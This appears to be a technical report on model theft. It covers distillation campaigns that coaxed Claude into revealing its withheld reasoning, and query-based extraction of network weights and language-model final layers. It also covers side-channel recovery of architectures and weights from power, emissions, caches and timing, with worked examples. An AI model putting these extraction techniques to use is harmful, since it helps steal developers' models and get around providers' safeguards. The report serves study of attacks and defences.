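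The distillers particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it writes before an answer, because a student model learns more from the steps than from the answer alone. Anthropic withholds the raw reasoning and gives customers an encrypted reference to it, which lets Claude use its earlier reasoning in later requests. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in a new session.

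OpenAI reported a similar campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026). The operators manipulated the model into reproducing its hidden reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption. In *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Downing (2026) reports a total of 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts.

A distiller doesn't need an account. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought conversations from data vendors, who had got them from services through which customers accessed Claude. Those customers had no part in the distillation and probably didn't know about it.

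### What counts as theft

In July 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had advanced independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026).

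US agencies repeated the accusation in September and said that distillation was the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. According to eSecurity Planet, China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral technique.

*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who also complained that the US hadn't produced evidence. Anthropic has since published much more detail, though its account of Moonshot's campaign mostly concerns its Opus models, not Fable. It traced the February campaigns through network addresses, payment patterns and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders can't check it without Anthropic's logs. OpenAI gave less detail, and *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass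 used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that it offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, contains a mistake about dates. It says that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the sources it lists include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the claim can't be right as written. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, as a source for Moonshot.

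Calling the distillation campaigns "theft" would be disputed even if everyone agreed on the facts. Nobody took Claude's weights, and Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method. It objects to covert, industrial-scale copying without permission, usually through fake accounts. Using stolen cards and login details is a crime regardless of how the answers are used, and the campaigns also broke Anthropic's terms of service.

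It is much less clear that a customer who pays for an answer and trains on it has stolen anything. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, so Anthropic probably has no copyright in Claude's answers. Anthropic's argument is mainly economic. The company told lawmakers that distillation turns American investment into a subsidy for foreign competitors.

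### Reading weights from bends

Solving for the weights relies on the same bends in the network's output that Li and colleagues used to check recovered HPNN keys. They had the locked weights, so they could predict where the bends should be. An attacker with only query access has to find the bends first, then calculate the weights from them.

The neuron from the first section has weights 3 and −2 and a bias of −1, and the next layer multiplies its activation by 2. The output is

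f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂ − 1)

The attacker sends inputs along a straight line and watches how fast the output changes. The rate changes where the neuron switches on, for example at the point (1, 1), where its sum is zero. From there, the attacker takes small steps forwards and backwards:

| What changes | Output after +0.1 | Output after −0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
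| x₂ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

Dividing the first two totals by 0.1 gives weights of size 6 and 4. Changing both inputs gives a total of 0.2, which is the difference between 0.6 and 0.4 rather than their sum, so the weights have opposite signs. The sum must be zero at (1, 1), so weights of 6 and −4 require a bias of −2.

All three numbers are twice the true ones, but this doesn't matter, because a smaller multiplier in the next layer makes up for it.

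Other neurons in a real network also affect the output, but near the bend they change it at a constant rate. Their effects therefore cancel when the attacker adds the outputs from the forward and backward steps and subtracts twice the output at the bend.

The attacker can't tell from the bend which side the neuron is active on. ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) differ by z, which is a straight line, so weights 6 and −4 with bias −2 produce the same bend as −6 and 4 with bias 2. With a single neuron, the attacker can see which side gives zero, but in a full layer the other neurons hide this. Trying every combination of signs for a layer of 256 neurons could take 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

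The attacker then works through the remaining layers one at a time, as in the attack on HPNN.

### From scores to labels

Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used this method to recover a digit classifier with about 100,000 parameters. The recovery took around three million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. But the method still had to search for the signs, so it couldn't handle wide, deep networks.

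In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a way to determine the signs without trying every combination. On a network with eight layers of 256 neurons, this took about half an hour on a 256-core computer. They used the 2020 method for the rest of the weights. Foerster and colleagues then combined improved versions of both steps in one attack, but tested it only on networks with up to 100 hidden neurons. Measuring the bends now took more of the time than determining the signs, and accounted for most of the total.

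All these attacks need the network's exact scores. Many services return only the winning category, which at first seemed a strong defence. Chen and colleagues' (2024) attack on such services worked only on networks with up to four hidden neurons.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues removed this limit in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2025). Their attacker looks for inputs where the network's answer switches between two categories, such as "dog" and "car". These inputs form a boundary made of flat pieces, with a corner wherever a hidden neuron switches on or off. The attacker can follow the boundary from corner to corner and use the corners to calculate the weights.

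The new attack recovered all 935,370 parameters of a classifier for small colour photographs on an ordinary server with a GPU. The earlier attack by Chen and colleagues would have needed about 2²⁵⁶ steps. The new attack can miss a neuron that has no effect on the decision boundary, but its developers consider this unlikely in a normally trained network.

| Attack | Hidden neurons | Parameters | What the attacker sees |
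|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020 | 128 | About 100,000 | Scores with 64-bit precision |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2024 (signs only) | 2,048 | About 1.25 million | Scores with 64-bit precision |
| Foerster and colleagues, 2024 | 100 | 7,650 | Scores with 64-bit precision |
| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2025 | 832 | 935,370 | Only the winning category |

Low numerical precision remains a serious obstacle to these attacks. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) point out in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that the attacks, including the one that uses only labels, typically need a network that calculates with 64-bit numbers. Most deployed networks use 16 bits or fewer. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart, so rounding can hide the tiny changes an attacker has to measure.

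Qaiss and colleagues add that the attacks work best on simple networks whose layers don't get wider, since wide layers cause the same difficulty as in the attack on HPNN. In 2026, Coqueret and colleagues extended the approach to networks that aren't fully connected, but it is still far from working on modern language models, which have billions of parameters and often use functions without sharp bends.

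### The last layer of a language model

Part of a language model is much easier to recover. Its last layer turns a list of hidden numbers into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually far larger than the list, so the scores can't vary freely.

Suppose a model has five tokens and only two hidden numbers, h₁ and h₂, and its scores are h₁, h₂, h₁ + h₂, 2h₁ + h₂ and h₁ − h₂. Three prompts might give:

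| Hidden numbers | Scores |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 | (1, 2, 3, 4, −1) |
| 3, 1 | (3, 1, 4, 7, 2) |
| 5, 5 | (5, 5, 10, 15, 0) |

The third list of scores is twice the first plus the second. Any three lists from this model are linearly dependent, because two hidden numbers allow only two independent directions. An attacker who doesn't know how many hidden numbers there are can find out by sending prompts until new lists stop adding independent directions, then counting those directions. The attacker can also recover the weights of the last layer from the lists, apart from an unknown mixing of the hidden numbers.

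In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tried this on two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, with the company's approval. They found that ada has 1,024 hidden numbers and babbage 2,048, and recovered both last layers for under $20. Because of rounding, real lists are never exactly dependent, but the strength of the variation drops sharply after the true number of directions, much as it did for ArrowRevelio's mask vectors. The team also measured the hidden size of GPT-3.5-turbo but kept it secret, and estimated that recovering that model's last layer would cost less than $2,000.

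OpenAI's interface showed probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it let customers raise the score of any token they chose. The researchers raised the scores of a few tokens at a time until the interface had shown a probability for every token, then subtracted the increase to recover the original scores.

The researchers suggested removing the option or limiting how customers could combine it with probabilities, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in similar ways. They also suggested adding small, meaningless directions to the last layer after training, so that an attacker would count too many directions. The last layer can't generate text without the rest of the model, and this method can't recover the earlier layers because they aren't linear. The attack mainly revealed model sizes that the companies had kept secret.

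### Limits, bans and altered answers

A limit on queries per account stops a careless copier, but one with thousands of accounts can stay under it. The February campaigns averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account in total. Moonshot passed its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, each sending about six requests a day on average, which is fewer than many honest customers send. But on its busiest day Alibaba averaged over 800 exchanges per account, which a provider could notice.

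Providers therefore look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Anthropic describes nearly identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Looking for such patterns helped Anthropic catch MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. The agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use.

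Bans have had less effect. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to another set. Identity checks can also be evaded, and Uren describes agents who travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass the checks. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers the purchase of customers' conversations harder to stop than direct queries, since those customers may have done nothing unusual.

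Safeguards can still make one model a less attractive target than another. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. Fable's safeguards protected it, but Zhipu still got answers from a leading model.

Giving less detailed answers also provides only limited protection. It made recovering a model's last layer much harder, but labels alone were enough to recover a small classifier, and text alone is enough to distil a language model. Hiding the reasoning makes an answer less useful for training a student model, so distillers try to extract it. One laboratory sent over 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory then used the successful ones on a larger scale. A common technique was to alter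 the conversation that precedes the hidden reasoning, and Anthropic has since stopped new accounts from doing this.

The agencies also suggest that providers subtly change their answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful as training data. They acknowledge in the same advisory that distillers already check the quality of answers to detect such measures. A provider that wrongly suspects a paying customer would also give that customer worse answers.

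An owner can train a network to resist exact recovery. In *Train to Defend* (2025), Kurian and Aysu add a training penalty that makes the neurons in a layer more alike. The attacker has to work out which bends belong to the same neuron, which is difficult when several neurons have nearly the same weights. The penalty changed accuracy by less than one percentage point and didn't slow the network down. Attacks that recovered ordinary networks in 14 minutes to four hours failed on the protected ones, even with much more time. The penalty doesn't prevent distillation, because the protected network still gives good answers.

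### When the model runs on the user's own device

Most of these defences depend on a server the owner controls. If the model runs on a customer's phone, the owner usually can't see the queries, compare accounts or ban anyone. The customer pays nothing per answer and can leave the device running overnight. At 100 queries a second, the three million queries for the 2020 attack would take a little over eight hours.

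*SpanKey*, one of the locks from the first section, assumes an attacker who can make only a limited number of queries. That is reasonable for an online service but hard to justify for a device in the attacker's hands, unless something on the device enforces the limit. A secure enclave could count queries and stop answering after a set number, but this might also block honest customers, who may use a camera or voice assistant thousands of times a day.

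The device may also hold the locked file, which shows the attacker the architecture. With some locks, the file helps far more. Li and colleagues, for example, recovered HPNN keys with far fewer queries because they could read the weights and lacked only the signs. A device's owner can also combine queries with measurements of its power use or emissions.

Phones and cameras rarely calculate with 64-bit numbers, and this low precision gives on-device models some protection against exact recovery from queries alone, but almost none against distillation. On-device models also tend to be small and specialised, so imitating them takes fewer examples and less computing power than imitating a large chatbot.

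## Side channels that reveal a model's architecture

Someone who owns or shares the machine that runs a locked model can measure the model as it runs, as well as query it. Encryption hides the values of the weights but not how much computation each layer takes. Che and Wang warn in *DNNCloak* that attackers can extract a model's structure even when the model is encrypted and the processor is trusted.

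Each kind of layer leaves its own pattern in the chip's power use and emissions, which rise and fall with the chip's work. In an image classifier's convolutional layers, which consist of filters, the chip fetches a few weights and calculates with them for a long time. In a fully connected layer, where every neuron takes every input, the chip uses each weight only once per picture and spends much of its time fetching weights. A pooling layer, which shrinks the picture by keeping, for example, only the largest value in each 2 × 2 square, has no weights to fetch.

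### Counting encrypted bytes

Suppose a chip stores each number as one encrypted byte and moves it once per layer. The attacker gives it a 3,072-byte picture (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) and watches the wiring between the chip and its memory. The chip reads the 3,072 bytes and another 2,400 bytes that it never changes. It then writes 6,272 bytes, which it reads again when the next layer starts. The 2,400 bytes must be weights, and the 6,272 bytes must be the layer's output.

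If the layer has K filters of R × R pixels, each covering three colours, then 3·R²·K = 2,400 (ignoring biases). Only six pairs of whole numbers satisfy this. Each filter produces a square output, so 6,272 divided by K must also be a square number:

| Filter width R | Filters K | 6,272 ÷ K | Output width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 7.84 | Impossible |
| 2 | 200 | 31.36 | Impossible |
| 4 | 50 | 125.44 | Impossible |
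| 5 | 32 | 196 | 14 |
| 10 | 8 | 784 | 28 |
| 20 | 2 | 3,136 | 56 |

Weerasena and Mishra (2023), in *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators*, give the formula that links the widths:

output width = (input width − R + 2P) / S + 1

P is the padding, the number of blank pixels added at each edge, and S is the stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. Designers usually round the division down. Filters 10 or 20 pixels wide would need a blank border wider than the filter, which no sensible designer would choose. That leaves 32 filters of 5 × 5 pixels.

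Two ordinary designs still fit. The filter may move two pixels at a time, which gives a width of 14. Or it may move one pixel at a time, which gives a width of 28, and the chip may then pool the result down to 14 before writing it. The pooled version needs about 1.9 million multiplications instead of 470,000, so the layer's duration would probably show which design the chip uses. The attacker now knows the next layer's input size and can repeat the calculation there.

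### Memory traffic

When several designs fit each layer, the number of possible structures for the whole network multiplies. Weerasena and Mishra cite an earlier attack, based on memory traffic and execution time, that left 24 possible structures for AlexNet, an image classifier. They reduce the ambiguity by also watching traffic inside the accelerator, where the number of times a value is reused depends on the filter's size and stride. In their experiments, this recovered the complete structures of AlexNet, two other image classifiers and YOLOv2, an object detector.

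Someone probing the memory wiring can't see that internal traffic. Weerasena and Mishra mention malicious circuits that someone might add while designing or making the chip, which is a much stronger assumption than access to the wiring. They also worked with generic accelerator designs, so their result doesn't show that the attack works on a particular product.

DeepSniffer, from 2020, applied the idea to a GPU. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025), which surveys earlier attacks, reports that DeepSniffer combined memory traffic with electromagnetic emissions on an NVIDIA K40. It recovered the order and connections of the layers, but not their detailed settings.

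An untrusted operating system can sometimes see which pages of memory a secure enclave requests, even though it can't read them. Forough and colleagues point out that a language model repeats a predictable sequence of memory accesses for every token, and that another customer on the same machine might observe this sequence. But they found no systematic study of what these patterns reveal about language models inside enclaves.

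### Timing and shared caches

An attacker can time a model's answers without access to the hardware, but one duration reveals little about a network with dozens of layers. Kurian and colleagues list a 2018 attack that estimated the number of layers from timing on a server processor. It worked only for models the attacker already knew, and revealed none of the layers' other settings.

Timing reveals more when it depends on the numbers being processed. Some chips skip multiplications by zero to save time. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes an attack that used the resulting timing differences to predict a network's answers. Ordinary processors can also take longer to calculate with extremely small numbers. Northeastern University's *Cheng Gongye PhD Dissertation Defense* (2023) summarises an attack that used these timing differences to recover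 a network's parameters. According to Kurian and colleagues, that attack covered only fully connected networks.

An attacker can get much more detailed timing information from a shared cache, a small, fast memory that keeps recently used data and code close to the processor. The attacker runs a program on the same processor as the model, removes a piece of shared code from the cache, waits, and then measures how long the code takes to load again. If it loads quickly, the model has used it in the meantime.

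Many models use the same public library to multiply matrices, which it does in blocks. If it handled 64 columns at a time, an attacker who counted 12 blocks would know the matrix had between 705 and 768 columns. Cache Telepathy, the best-known attack of this kind, targeted a four-core Intel processor in 2020. Kurian and colleagues report that it recovered the arrangement of the layers and most of their dimensions, but not the strides, the type of pooling or some of the activation functions.

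The attacker has to share a processor with the model, which is possible in a cloud but much less likely on someone else's phone. Similar attacks on GPUs have become harder. Leaky DNN, also from 2020, used performance counters to monitor a GPU as it switched between two customers' programs. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) note in *Energon* that newer GPUs often disable these counters or restrict them to administrators.

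### Power and emissions, from CSI NN onwards

CSI NN showed in 2019 that electromagnetic emissions could reveal a network's structure. It targeted microcontrollers, the small processors in simple devices, which perform one multiplication after another. An observer can therefore see repeated patterns in a trace (the recording of one run) and count neurons and layers. Activation functions take different amounts of time, so the observer can often tell them apart too. For fully connected networks, CSI NN recovered the number of neurons and layers, the activation functions and the weights. For image classifiers, Kurian and colleagues say it did not recover the filter sizes, strides or padding.

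Side channels are harder to read on accelerators, which perform many multiplications at once. Potluri and Koushanfar, in *Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware*, found that 64% of research on such attacks and defences covered hardware that calculates one step at a time, although most current products work in parallel.

Later researchers attacked parallel hardware, including Intel's Neural Compute Stick and NVIDIA's small Jetson boards. Most of them trained a classifier on traces from known networks and used it to identify the victim's architecture. This works well if that architecture was in the training set, but the classifier can't identify one it wasn't trained on.

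### An accelerator whose design was encrypted

*Side-Channel-Assisted Reverse-Engineering of Encrypted DNN Hardware Accelerator IP* (Gongye, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a commercial accelerator whose design the researchers could not read, the deep-learning processing unit (DPU) from AMD-Xilinx. Customers load the DPU onto an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. Northeastern University describes it as the most complex commercial FPGA accelerator with an encrypted design.

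The encryption covers the description of the circuit, not the customers' neural networks. *Evil from Within* (2023), a study of malicious changes to the same accelerator, explains that the description is available on GitHub but encrypted under the industry standard IEEE 1735. The study also found that an attacker could recover the description, alter it and encrypt it again, so the encryption already offered weak protection. Gongye and colleagues instead got information about the design from the chip's emissions.

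Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, summarise what the emissions revealed. They showed how the DPU divides up its input, how many pixels and channels it processes at once, and which parts of the circuit handle which channels. (A channel is one grid of numbers, such as the red values of a picture or the output of one filter.)

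An observer can use this schedule to work out a layer's dimensions from the patterns they see. If a chip processes 16 input channels at a time, a layer with 64 channels takes four rounds and a layer with 128 takes eight, so someone who can recognise a round can count the rounds and estimate the number of channels. The schedule also shows when the chip uses a particular weight. An attacker needs that timing before trying to recover the weight from power use or emissions.

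Sources differ on how much of the customer's model Gongye and colleagues recovered. An AI-written review of their conference talk credits them with "full model parameter recovery". Kurian and colleagues say Gongye's team recovered only the arrangement of the layers and the weights of the first two layers of an image classifier, without the padding, strides or activation functions. In its summary of Gongye's dissertation, Northeastern University says only that the findings make later attacks on architecture and parameters easier. The smaller result is more credible because it comes from specialists and fits Gongye's own description.

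Other researchers have since built on the study. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) describes an attack on the data inside an accelerator. The attacker must know the accelerator's schedule, and the paper cites Gongye and colleagues as evidence that attackers can learn it even when the design is encrypted. A Georgia Tech thesis, *Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis of Deep-Learning Architectures on Reconfigurable Edge Hardware*, presents SNATCH, which uses the DPU's emissions to extract the architecture of the network running on it.

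### TPUXtract tests one layer at a time

Kurian and colleagues designed TPUXtract to recover architectures the attacker has never seen. They attacked Google's Edge TPU, a small-device accelerator whose internal design is secret.

They list 5,528 possible settings for a layer, including its type, filter size and number of neurons. A classifier trained to recognise every two-layer combination would have to cover about 30 million cases, and each further layer would multiply that number by 5,528. The attacker also can't simply study each layer in isolation, because a layer's emissions depend on the size of its input, which the layers before it determine.

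TPUXtract avoids this by using a second model on the same device. The attacker runs every possible first layer, records its emissions, and compares each recording with the beginning of the victim's trace. The best match becomes the first layer of the attacker's model. The attacker then tests each possible second layer on top of it, and continues layer by layer until the model accounts for the victim's whole trace. The work grows in proportion to the number of layers, much as it does when Li and colleagues recover an HPNN key.

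TPUXtract recovered an average of 99.91% of the settings across 18 image-processing networks, with no errors on 14 of them. In MobileNet V2, the one mistake among 308 settings was a layer with 963 neurons instead of 965. Each layer took about three hours, so the 28 layers of MobileNet V1 would take three and a half days and the 242 layers of EfficientDet-Lite0 about a month.

The accuracy figure assumes that the attacker correctly guesses where some layers get their inputs. In 17 of the 18 networks, some layers combine the outputs of two earlier layers. The emissions show that such a layer exists, but often not which earlier layers feed it. Kurian and colleagues could find the sources for layers that add their inputs by setting other layers' weights to zero, though a real attacker would need a way to do that to the victim's model. This didn't work for layers that join their inputs end to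 end.

The published list of settings also contains no 1 × 1 filters, which MobileNet and many other networks use heavily. An attack on these networks would need a longer list, and probably more time per layer. The attack recovers no weights, but it shows that a secret chip design and an unfamiliar network are not enough to hide the architecture from someone who owns the device and can run their own models on it.

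### Settings of a dataflow accelerator

A dataflow accelerator gives each layer of a network its own part of the chip, so all layers work at once on different inputs. The owner chooses how many calculations each layer does in parallel and how many bits each number has. In a 2025 study, Lomet and colleagues recovered these two choices, but they assumed that the attacker already knew the network.

In one attack, a sensor measured changes in power from the same FPGA as the accelerator, where another customer of a shared chip might place it. The target was a five-layer digit classifier with eight possible configurations, which combined four degrees of parallelism with either four-bit or six-bit numbers. A second classifier, trained on power traces from all eight, identified the configuration with over 95% accuracy in 337 milliseconds. Averaging four traces removed the remaining errors and took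 421 milliseconds.

Choosing among eight known configurations is far easier than finding one of thousands of possible layers, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a network's architecture is hidden. The study is useful mainly because attacks on weights often assume that the attacker knows these settings.

### Language models and data-centre GPUs

Chaudhuri and colleagues attacked transformers, the architecture behind most language models, without touching the hardware. NVIDIA's monitoring software reports a GPU's power use and temperature to ordinary users. When several customers share a GPU, each may see readings for the whole chip, because the sensors can't measure each customer's usage separately. Larger transformers draw more power and heat the chip faster.

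Using two minutes of readings from an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre GPU, the researchers trained a classifier to sort eight public language models into four families. Its average accuracy was 89%. Within two of the families, further classifiers identified the number of layers or attention heads (parallel parts of an attention block) with 100% accuracy. With another program running on the same GPU, accuracy on these tasks fell to 92% and 87%, although the researchers claim 100% in both conditions in the paper's summary.

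The models were mostly translation systems, with up to about three billion parameters. The classifier only had to choose among models it had already seen, which would not include a provider's unpublished model. NVIDIA responded that customers should turn off these readings for sensitive uses, such as confidential computing.

An observer near a GPU can get more detail from its emissions. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) used a magnetic sensor to recover the full structure of three kinds of image classifier, including the 101-layer ResNet-101. The magnetic signal drops sharply each time the GPU finishes one step and waits to start the next, so each drop marks a boundary between steps.

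Xiao, Feng and colleagues extended the range to several metres, even through walls, with an attack called ModelSpy, presented in 2026. Nanowerk (2026) reports tests on five types of GPU, and Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* gives a best accuracy of 97.6% for the layer structure. A data centre full of identical GPUs would produce more interference than a room with one computer.

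For large language models, the emissions have so far revealed more about how people use a model than about its design. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recorded the emissions of an NVIDIA RTX 4090 while it ran a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Each token appeared as a separate burst of activity, and larger batches of requests took longer. They assumed the attacker already knew the architecture, so they didn't try to recover it. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) likewise aims to recover users' prompts and the model's answers rather than the model itself.

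### What the architecture is worth

An attacker who trains a substitute on a model's answers has to choose the substitute's architecture. Knowing the original's architecture saves trial and error and may make the two models agree more often. Chaudhuri and colleagues used recovered architectural details to build substitutes for two of Google's image classifiers, and 83% to 99% of the altered pictures that fooled the substitutes also fooled the originals. They didn't test substitutes with the wrong architecture, so it is unclear how much the recovered details contributed.

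The architecture matters more to someone who wants the exact weights. An attacker who solves for the weights needs to know how many neurons each layer has. An attacker who instead infers them from power use or emissions has to predict the chip's calculations, which depend on the architecture. Kurian and colleagues describe recovering the architecture and then the weights as a way to build a substitute that closely matches the original.

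Often, though, there is little to steal, because an adapted public model usually keeps its published architecture, which is why Horvath and colleagues could treat the architecture as known. Chaudhuri and colleagues observe that the most popular transformers share a small set of layer and head counts. Identifying one of the 16 public language and image models they studied takes only four bits, whereas the weights of even a small language model take up billions.

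Most locks on stored weights leave the architecture readable in the file, so a thief who has the file learns nothing new by measuring layer sizes. Side channels reveal more when the design is unpublished and the owner hides the whole model, either in an encrypted file that only an enclave can open or on a confidential GPU. For example, Carlini and colleagues used the answers from OpenAI's models to work out model sizes that the company had kept secret.

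Even when an architecture is not original, knowing it can reveal which public model the developer started from. ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio need that public model to undo the locks they target, and a thief who knows the number and size of the layers has far fewer candidates to try.

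## Recovering weights and keys from power and electromagnetic measurements

Once an attacker knows a model's architecture, the same measurements can help them work out its weights. A chip uses slightly more power to handle some numbers than others, and its electromagnetic emissions vary in the same way. These differences are large enough for an attacker to test guesses about a weight, but too small to read the weight directly off a trace.

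The standard method is correlation power analysis. For every possible value of a secret, the attacker predicts how the chip's power use would vary if that value were correct, then compares the predictions with many recorded traces of its actual power use. Cryptographers developed the method to find keys in encryption chips, but it can also recover weights, and it works with electromagnetic emissions as well as power.

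### Testing one guess at a time

The Hamming weight of a binary number is the number of 1 bits in it. On many chips, storing or moving a number takes more power when its Hamming weight is higher.

Suppose a chip multiplies its inputs by a secret weight of 3, and the attacker sends 1, 3, 5 and 7. The products are 3, 9, 15 and 21, or 11, 1001, 1111 and 10101 in binary, so their Hamming weights are 2, 2, 4 and 3. If the chip uses 20 units of power plus 5 for every 1 bit, the attacker measures 30, 30, 40 and 35 units.

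For each guess, the attacker multiplies the inputs by the guessed weight, counts the 1 bits in each product and calculates the correlation between the counts and the traces. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists rise and fall together. Adding a constant to either list or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so the attacker doesn't need to know the 20 or the 5.

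| Guess | Products | 1 bits | Correlation with the traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 6, 10, 14 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 3, 9, 15, 21 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5, 15, 25, 35 | 2, 4, 3, 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 6, 18, 30, 42 | 2, 2, 4, 3 | 1 |

The guess 6 ties with the correct answer because doubling a binary number only shifts its bits and adds a zero. The guesses 12 and 24 would tie too.

A neuron breaks most of these ties because it adds its products together. Suppose the running total, or partial sum, is 1 when the chip adds the new product. With a weight of 3, the next partial sums are 4, 10, 16 and 22, which have 1, 2, 1 and 3 one-bits. With a weight of 6, they are 7, 19, 31 and 43, which have 3, 3, 5 and 4. The two lists of one-bit counts have a correlation of −0.09, so the attacker can easily tell the weights apart.

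Attackers therefore usually target partial sums, one weight at a time. Once they have recovered the earlier weights, they can calculate the previous partial sum, which leaves only the next weight unknown. For a 16-bit weight, they have to test at most 65,536 values, rather than the 2¹⁴⁴ combinations for all nine weights of a small filter. After recovering a layer's weights, they calculate its activations and use them as the known inputs to the next layer.

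When a chip overwrites one number with another, its power use often depends on how many bits change, a count called the Hamming distance. For example, going from 1 (001) to 4 (100) changes two bits.

### Weights recovered from real devices

Batina, Bhasin and colleagues were among the first to recover a network's weights from power or electromagnetic measurements, using an attack now known as CSI NN (*CSI Neural Network*, 2018). Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues extended the method to edge GPUs, the small GPUs in robots and smart cameras (*BarraCUDA*, 2023). Horvath and colleagues then attacked the specialised matrix circuits of newer GPUs with Kraken, published in March 2026. In October 2026, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues recovered a 32-bit weight exactly (*Guess My Weight*).

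| Attack | Hardware | What it recovered | What the attacker already had |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI NN | Microcontrollers | Weights of small networks, to limited precision | The inputs |
| BarraCUDA, 16-bit weights | Edge GPU | 9,564 parameters in two layers | The architecture, the inputs and an identical device to practise on |
| BarraCUDA, 8-bit weights | Newer edge GPU | 316 parameters in one layer | The same |
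| Kraken, close to the chip | Newer edge GPU | All 288 weights in the first of two layers | The architecture and the ability to choose inputs |
| Kraken, from a metre away | Desktop GPU running a language model | One weight, with two others narrowed down | The architecture, the inputs and seven neighbouring weights in each case |
| *Guess My Weight* | Microcontroller | One weight out of 67 | The architecture, the ability to choose inputs, and practice on the same board |

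Sources disagree about how much CSI NN recovered. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) lists CSI NN's largest target as a network with four hidden layers of 200 neurons, which would have about 279,000 weights, but says that the attack didn't recover the biases. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) says that it recovered the biases too. Qaiss and colleagues count CSI NN among attacks that recovered only a few weights from the early layers of small models. Batina worked on both CSI NN and this later study, so the study's more modest description is probably the safest.

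As with architectures, weights are harder to recover from parallel hardware. Brosch and colleagues simulated an accelerator whose units all multiply the same input by different weights at once. The attacker can predict the power use of only one unit, so the others act as noise. If 16 units contribute equally and independently, the correlation for the correct guess falls from 1 to 0.25. In the simulation, the signal-to-noise ratio approached zero with more than 16 units.

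Attackers can compensate for a weak signal by recording more traces, or measure emissions close to one part of the chip. Even then, parallel computation can mix several weights into each result. Brosch and colleagues note that Gongye's team, who attacked the encrypted AMD-Xilinx accelerator, could recover weights only from filters with one input channel and one output channel.

BarraCUDA needed up to 20 million traces to recover 16-bit weights, and collecting them took ten days. Each weight then took about six minutes to calculate, so a million weights would take more than 11 years on one machine, although many machines could share the work. The attack on 8-bit weights stopped after one layer because the GPU adds four products in a single step. In later layers, the attacker would have to guess four weights together, from about 4.3 billion combinations.

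In the first layer, an attacker can avoid this by choosing inputs that set three of the four products to zero. The inputs to deeper layers depend on all the earlier layers and are much harder to control. Horvath and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources to recover a full model, but that a well-funded company or state would have them. When they told NVIDIA about the attack, it advised customers to prevent physical access.

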